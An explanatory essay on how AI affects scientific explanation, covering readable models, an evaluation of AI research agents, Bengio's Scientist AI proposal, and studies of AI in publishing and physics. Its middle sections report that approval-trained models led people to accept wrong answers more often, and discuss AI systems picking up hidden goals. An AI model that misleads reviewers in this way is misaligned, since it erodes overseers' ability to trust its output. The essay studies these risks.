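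An intervention can distinguish between formulas that fit the data equally well. If a heater raises greenhouse B to 22 °C without changing the light, the first formula predicts 16 centimetres of growth, the second 24 and the third 20. The measurements must be precise enough to tell these predictions apart. If growth has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres across plants, one plant would provide little evidence, but the average of 25 plants would have a standard error of 1 centimetre. The heater must also change only the temperature. If it dried the soil, the plants might grow less for a reason that none of the formulas includes.

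Testing predictions outside the original range can distinguish some rival explanations but not others. A new greenhouse with 14 hours of light and a temperature of 24 °C would not help scientists choose between light and temperature, because all three formulas predict 28 centimetres. But suppose a fourth theory says that light drives growth only up to 12 hours a day. It fits the table as well as the first formula, yet at 16 hours it predicts 24 centimetres, while the first predicts 32. Scientists therefore need to know how the rivals differ before they can choose a useful test. The asthma rule would have passed any number of tests on new records from the same hospitals, but would have failed as soon as a hospital relied on it to send patients home.

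### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper that people making important decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones instead. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't match it everywhere, because then it would be the model. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are.

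Her second argument is that the Rashomon effect can help. If many models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. Her example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. Three rules predicted this about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret and which may use more than 130 pieces of information. The rules use only age, sex and the number of previous offences, and anyone can read them and object to them.

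Critics reply that readable models are less accurate on some tasks. In the pneumonia project, a neural network scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the readable method the researchers preferred scored 0.77. They accepted the lower score because the network might have learned something as dangerous as the asthma rule without anyone being able to see it. Caruana and colleagues later built readable models of pneumonia risk that were about as accurate as the opaque ones they tried, which supports Rudin's view that the loss of accuracy is often avoidable.

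Rudin's case is strongest when the data are a table whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure, whereas a single pixel or amino acid means little by itself. Rudin accepts that neural networks are the best tool for images and has worked on networks that justify an answer by pointing to similar parts of stored pictures. But nobody has a readable model that predicts protein structures as well as AlphaFold does, so biologists who insisted on one would lose most of AlphaFold's usefulness.

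All three greenhouse formulas are readable, but readability has a further limitation in science. An expert can notice an absurd mechanism in a readable model, as doctors did with asthma, but only an experiment will expose a wrong mechanism that is plausible.

### What reviewers can detect

Proof checkers can settle whether a proof is valid, but for most scientific explanations a person has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, then asked researchers who had worked on those papers to grade the results.

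The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken software and ran hundreds of experiments without help. This impressed the reviewers, who also found a few minor results interesting, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

In one paper, the agent looked for ways to detect when new data no longer resemble the training data of a model that makes predictions from tables. It tested six signals from inside the model, found that none helped much, and concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since an untested signal might have worked.

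A second AI agent, which saw only the finished paper, had already given the first agent the same criticism, writing that a failure of six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage". These AI reviews raised many of the objections the human experts later made, and none recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision. But they listed serious and trivial faults side by side, and the agents responded by adding qualifications instead of running better experiments. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, said its hedging often obscured what the agent had done and found.

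Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' records and found no significant sign of hidden or misrepresented results. If anything, the agents gave up their more exciting claims too readily when small tests contradicted them. So the papers were mostly honest about what the agents did, but still drew conclusions that did not follow.

This evidence comes from two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and they had their own preferred answers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Because both papers were bad, we can't tell from the study whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper or rejected any paper.

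Most reviewers know much less about the question than these did. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A company that submits many AI-written papers and announces only the acceptances can therefore succeed partly by luck.

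Persuasive writing can also mislead reviewers. In a 2024 study, Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a language model's answers within a few minutes. After training that rewarded the model for human approval, it was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming problems. Bansal and colleagues had found in 2021 that adding explanations to an AI system's advice made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right.

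Arguments from AI can also change what people believe. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Neither study tested scientists on questions in their own field, where they may be harder to persuade, but together the studies suggest that how persuasive an argument is is a poor guide to whether it is right.

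Even a modest error rate is serious when most proposed explanations are false. Suppose a machine offers 100 mechanisms, of which 20 are true, and a reviewer accepts 18 of the true ones and 20 of the 80 false ones. Of the 38 accepted mechanisms, 47% are true. If better writing leads the reviewer to accept 40 of the false ones instead, that share falls to 31%.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the problem begins with how developers train AI systems. A system that learns to imitate people or win their approval may pick up goals of its own, and its explanations may serve those goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would explain the world and answer questions but would not pursue goals. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to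 develop it.

The user enters a statement and receives the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. A language model instead calculates the probability of each possible next word, which depends on what people tend to write.

Scientist AI would sort its training data into two kinds to keep truth separate from what people write. Measurements, proven theorems and computed results would enter as facts. Nearly everything else would enter as a record that a particular person made a claim at a particular time. The system would then have to explain why the person made the claim, and one possible reason is that the claim is true.

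In the 2025 design, one part of the system proposes theories about causes and another uses them to answer questions. The system gives each theory a weight proportional to

2<sup>−n</sup> × (probability of the data if the theory is true)

where n is the number of bits needed to state the theory. This resembles minimum description length, except that the system keeps all the plausible theories instead of choosing one. Suppose it needs 10 bits to state that light drives growth in the greenhouses, 12 bits for temperature and 13 for both (the numbers are invented). All three fit the table perfectly, so their lengths alone decide their weights. Someone then heats greenhouse B to 22 °C and measures 24 centimetres of growth, with a standard error of 2 centimetres.

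| Theory | Weight before the experiment | Growth it predicts | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 73% | 16 cm | 0.1% |
| Temperature | 18% | 24 cm | 94% |
| Both | 9% | 20 cm | 6% |

Before the experiment, a system that reported only its best theory would have given light as the cause. Scientist AI would have given the same answer with 73% confidence and shown the user which alternatives remained. Bengio and colleagues say that scientists could also use such probabilities to design experiments. Heating one greenhouse, for example, is informative because the theories predict different results.

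*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version. The system can estimate a probability directly, or it can first use a component called the Explainer to suggest relevant statements, such as the steps of a possible proof of a mathematical conjecture. It estimates how likely the statements are, averages over several sets of them, and can show them to the user with the answer. The answer therefore depends on these statements by design, whereas a reasoning model's answer may have little to do with its written steps. But the probability of each statement still comes from a neural network, and people cannot read how the network computes it.

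Training would reward the system only for matching a fixed set of data, not for what happens after someone reads its answer, so it would have no incentive to persuade anyone. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a predictor that steers people towards serious harm. The system could also refuse to give an answer that it estimated was too dangerous to release, such as confirmation that someone's recipe for a toxin would work.

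### Objections to Scientist AI

Nobody has built the full system. According to the 2025 paper, its methods for weighing theories had worked only in narrow fields, on theories short enough for a fairly small network to write. The 2026 paper lists what sorting facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished procedure. Sorting them would be difficult in practice because most scientific measurements reach the public as claims in papers.

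Some critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, according to the summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Bengio. They also fear it will arrive too late, because leading models are improving quickly and are so expensive to match. Another objection is that customers want agents. Bengio now believes developers can turn the predictor into a capable agent while keeping its guarantees, but the 2025 paper warned that a user could create a dangerous agent by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do next and then doing it.

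Bengio and colleagues expect the system's theories to be readable because the system would favour short theories made of separate causes and effects. They claim that it could predict as well as or better than a single large network while being much easier to interpret, but they report no experiment that shows this. Short theories can still be hard to understand, and they concede that the reasoning behind a particular answer will often remain uninterpretable. They compare this with a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges by intuition how a stream will move. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but the paper does not show that these would ever cover all of the system's reasoning.

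In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that such a system might withhold information but would not lie. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has learned about the world instead of what a person would say.) Even if he is right, an honest system can be mistaken. Bengio and colleagues define honest answers as those that follow from the data and the starting assumptions and do not serve any goal. Their safety proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

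For science, the most important of these mistakes is failing to consider a theory at all. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to exploring a mountain range with only an altimeter. The explorer can measure the height of any spot but can't see the other peaks, and can be sure of finding them all only by visiting every spot. Bengio and colleagues would give the system every theory that people have already proposed, so it would miss only theories that everyone else has missed too. In the greenhouse example, the weights would add up to 100% even if no theory mentioned the real cause, such as extra carbon dioxide in the warmer greenhouses. The system could report 94% confidence that temperature was the cause and be wrong. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement that also needs independent verification, which in this example would mean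 measuring the air in the greenhouses.

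## What is happening to explanation in working science

Tests can show whether a machine's explanation is faithful or true, but not how often working scientists look for one. The evidence for that comes from what scientists build, publish and believe. It rarely shows what effect AI has had, because scientists choose their own tools.

### From formulas to predictors

Shalyt and colleagues argue that AI is repeating the history of physics in reverse. People first predicted patterns, as Mayan astronomers did when they used cycles to forecast events in the sky without any idea of gravity. Then they found laws such as Kepler's, which fitted the data without explaining them, and later developed theories such as Newton's, from which physicists could derive those laws. In AI, equations came first, from systems such as BACON, Eureqa and SINDy. The best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold and Google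 DeepMind's weather forecaster GraphCast, return accurate predictions but no equations.

They attribute this to human incentives, because developers have mostly aimed for accurate predictions, which neural networks can often make with less computation than explicit equations require.

Shalyt and colleagues admit that their history is approximate. Kepler believed he had found real causes and called his work "celestial physics". Maxwell reached his equations using an imaginary mechanism of spinning vortices, which physicists later discarded while keeping the equations. The claim about AI also covers only the most visible work, and it is hard to test because Shalyt and colleagues picked the examples themselves and did not count papers.

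They sort discoveries into three categories, which can overlap.

| Category | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|
| A: a new solution or capability | Laughlin's theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect | Protein structure and weather prediction |
| B: a new equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for dark matter; formulas for particle collisions |
| C: a new mathematical framework or principle | Calculus; general relativity | None |

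A discovery in category A can still be profound. The Schwarzschild metric is only one solution of Einstein's equations, but it led physicists to black holes.

### The formulas of 2026

The gluon formula that GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured belongs to category B. It appeared in February 2026, five years after AlphaFold's main success. In March, the same five researchers published a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

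*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a set of programs with which Anthropic's model Claude finds exact formulas for Feynman integrals, the quantities physicists add up to predict particle collisions. Physicists often calculate these integrals numerically, one point at a time. With BootLoops, Claude first proposes a family of functions that should contain the answer. The programs then calculate the integral to many digits and search for the combination of functions that matches. For instance, such a program could identify 3.2898681337 as π²/3. A program that tried enough combinations might match ten digits by luck, but not a hundred. NDTV Profit reports that the toolkit computed 30 complex integrals, 15 of them for the first time.

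In September, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* by the former physicist Matt von Hippel (2026) described a challenge he had issued to AI companies. Claude met it within about a month by calculating a "nine-loop" amplitude, a very fine correction to a particle collision in a simplified theory.

These results are evidence against a steady retreat from formulas. But BACON was built to find laws in measurements, whereas the gluon formula and the integrals follow from theories that physicists already had, and von Hippel chose his problem because researchers knew in principle how to solve it. AI-Newton did go from data to laws in 2025, but the laws were Newton's, so Category C is still empty.

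Shalyt and colleagues do not think a lack of creativity explains the gap, because new ideas are easy to find in a sufficiently large search space. They mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials, that Anthropic's model Fable produced in July 2026. It looked opaque at first, but people soon restated it in geometric terms and generalised it. They think the rare skill is judging which new idea is worth years of work. The best physicists seldom write down how they judge this, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes language models towards the consensus of a field, which a new framework has to contradict.

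Another possibility is that physics has few simple, testable theories left to find. Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing this by giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws, or by training a system without any text on general relativity and giving it only observations made before the theory. If systems could invent principles in these tests but never did so in real science, the obstacle might be the remaining problems. Shalyt and colleagues accept that accurate prediction without explanation may be the best available where large-scale behavior can't be separated from small-scale detail, as in much of chemistry and biology.

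### More papers, narrower topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest study of AI's effect on scientific publishing. It analysed 41.3 million papers, which according to Physics World date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine.

A language model picked out the papers that used AI. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.875 against experts' labels. According to AAP's *AI is boosting scientific careers but shrinking studies*, it found 310,957 such papers, which is about one paper in 133.

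| What the researchers compared | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Papers published per scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations received | About 4.85 times as many |
| Time to become a research leader | 1.37 years shorter |
| Range of topics | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement between scientists | 22% lower |

The first three rows compare scientists who use AI with those who don't, and the last two compare papers. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed each paper in an abstract space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how much of the space was covered by samples of AI papers and by samples of other papers. Engagement measures how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another. A low value suggests that many researchers are building on one popular result without building on each other's work.

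None of this shows that AI caused the differences. Suppose scientists in rich laboratories publish six papers a year and others publish two, with or without AI. If only the rich laboratories adopt AI, its users will publish three times as many papers as non-users even though it has no effect. Following the same scientists over time would help, but a scientist may start using AI in the same year that she gets a large grant.

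The evidence that AI narrows science has a similar problem. AI works best where large datasets exist, so AI papers would cluster there even if AI didn't change anyone's choice of topic. Papers that share almost any technique, such as X-ray crystallography, probably cover a smaller range of topics than papers in general. To show that AI was narrowing science as a whole, researchers would need evidence that it had drawn people away from questions with little data.

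The study also groups very different tools together. *The real reason science is broken*, an opinion article in Persuasion, argues that the study mostly captures scientists using data-processing and language tools to do their usual work faster. Breakthroughs such as those in protein biology came from systems designed for one problem.

AlphaFold provides better evidence about cause, because it supplied predicted structures for vast numbers of proteins whether or not individual scientists were interested in them. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure beforehand with proteins that did. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second, so AlphaFold seems to have broadened what scientists studied. Early drug development had not yet followed, and laboratories determined structures by experiment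 at almost the same rate as before.

Neither study measures explanation. Biologists could publish on twice as many proteins without learning more about why proteins fold as they do, and a field that concentrated on fewer topics might explain them better.

### Feeling that one understands

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI tools could leave scientists producing more while understanding less, without noticing. Their argument starts from the "illusion of explanatory depth". In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and the ratings fell after people tried to write out how the devices worked. Other experiments suggest that people confuse knowledge they can look up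 with knowledge they have. A scientist with an accurate predictor might likewise feel that she understands a phenomenon because she can predict it.

Messeri and Crockett also describe two related illusions. The first is an illusion of breadth, in which scientists may believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those their tools can test. If a program makes it easy to compare molecules by shape, chemists may gradually forget explanations that have nothing to do with shape. The second is an illusion of objectivity, in which scientists may think a tool is neutral, although it reflects the data and the people behind it. If most laboratories use the same few tools, they will share blind spots. In Li and colleagues' study of inequality research, all 25 AI models proposed very similar explanations, which is a version of this problem.

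Messeri and Crockett based this argument on psychology and did not test it on scientists. Later experiments have tested parts of it on other people. Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. People often overestimate themselves without AI too, so the result does not show how much of the error came from using ChatGPT.

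Bastani and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the illusion in an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students without one. In a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it, yet they did not think they had learned less. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

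Neither experiment shows that an experienced physicist would be fooled in the same way about her own subject, but this would be easy to test directly. Researchers could ask scientists to rate how well they understand a phenomenon after using a predictor, have them write an explanation, and then ask them to rate their understanding again. A control group would do the same after working with a formula. If the ratings fell much further in the predictor group, Messeri and Crockett would be right about at least one of the illusions they describe.

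### Better prediction inside an old framework

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called work within an accepted framework "normal science". Asimov Press warns of "hypernormal science", in which AI keeps improving predictions within current frameworks while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of questions.

Asimov Press uses cholera as its main example. In the mid-nineteenth century, the physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found more of them in low-lying districts. He thought harmful vapours collected there. In fact, those districts were closer to the contaminated Thames, but Farr had organised his records around air, and nothing in them suggested water as the cause. Asimov Press argues that an AI trained on those records could have predicted which neighbourhoods would suffer next and still missed the cause. Most machine-learning systems learn by reducing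 their errors on a dataset whose categories someone chose beforehand, so they are limited to those categories.

Better predictions might then remove the reason to look for a new framework. If Farr's maps had been accurate enough to send doctors to the right streets, the authorities might have seen little point in paying for a survey of the water supply.

Better prediction within an old framework can produce some of the best evidence against it. By 1859, astronomers could use Newton's theory to predict Mercury's path so precisely that Urbain Le Verrier noticed an unexplained drift of about a hundredth of a degree per century. Einstein's general relativity accounted for the drift in 1915.

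Le Verrier could see the anomaly in Mercury's orbit because he had a stated theory to compare with the observations. A neural network trained on Mercury's positions would have learned the drift along with the rest of the motion, and nobody would have seen an anomaly. Scientists can avoid this by keeping the theory and checking the network against it, as Yu and colleagues did with dusty plasma.

The rest of the cholera story also supports the reply. In 1854 John Snow compared cholera deaths in houses supplied by different water companies. He found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by a company that drew polluted water from the Thames in London, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by one that had moved its intake upstream. Farr came to accept that water carried the disease. Snow succeeded by adding each house's water company to the data. A program that only fits the data it is given cannot do that,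 but an AI agent that can order new measurements could, if it identified a possible gap in the data.

It is uncertain whether current systems would flag this possibility. Asimov Press describes the Automated Mathematician, a program from the late 1970s that reportedly rediscovered the prime numbers. Many of the concepts it "discovered" were already implicit in how its designer had encoded mathematics. Hypernormal science is still a forecast, because nobody has measured whether scientists with better predictors propose fewer new frameworks.

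### Thirty-six manuscripts in three months

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist and the creator of BootLoops, supervised Claude in an earlier project much as he would a graduate student. He reports in *Vibe physics* that this produced a theoretical physics paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, after more than 110 drafts. Claude was careless enough that Schwartz needed his own expertise to tell whether the work was accurate.

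In the summer of 2026, Schwartz instead looked for problems that suited the model. In *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, he explains that similar calculations turn up in very different sciences, so methods from particle physics can be useful in ecology or genetics. According to NDTV Profit, he reports 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. They include a model of how forest trees live and die, a study of 5.7 billion pairs of human mutations, and a database of word stress in 6,072 languages.

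Anthropic's summary of the post says the connections Claude found were often "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first". An ecologist told Schwartz that colleagues would probably meet one finding "with a shrug". NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* adds that a specialist had to reframe the question before it became promising. Schwartz concludes that researchers cannot trust Claude to judge what is interesting and must supply the "taste" themselves. Shalyt and his co-authors think AI lacks this skill.

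The account comes from one enthusiastic user and appears on the website of the company that makes the model. Manuscripts are not yet accepted results, and 36 in three months is one every two and a half days, far too fast for anyone to study 18 fields.

Schwartz says he can judge Claude's claims in physics but tends simply to agree with them in fields he doesn't know, which is close to what Messeri and Crockett feared. BootLoops offers some protection, because ordinary programs compute every number and, as Schwartz puts it, "no result rests on the model's judgment". That makes the calculations more reliable, but a person still has to decide whether a correct number answers a question worth asking.

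Other scientists give a similar picture of Claude Science, a research assistant that Anthropic announced in June 2026. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie spoke to two scientists to whom Anthropic had given early access. Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain cancer, said that its suggestions for the next analysis very often included the three he already had in mind, plus a couple he had not thought of. Jerome Lecoq, at the Allen Institute in Seattle, found that it wrote literature reviews quickly but made occasional mistakes, and he thought people were better at connecting distant ideas.

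Schwartz, by contrast, considers connecting distant fields one of the model's great strengths. The two may be describing different kinds of connection. An integral in statistics can have exactly the same form as one in particle physics, so a system that covers both fields can detect the match and check it by calculation. Two ideas in neuroscience may be related without sharing an equation, which makes the link harder to confirm.

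Schwartz spent weeks coding to get results for one of his papers, and Claude reproduced them in about 20 minutes. He hopes physicists freed from such work will spend more time on concepts, but he is unsure how to train students. Many of today's experts developed their judgement partly by doing long calculations themselves, and their successors may have to develop it some other way.
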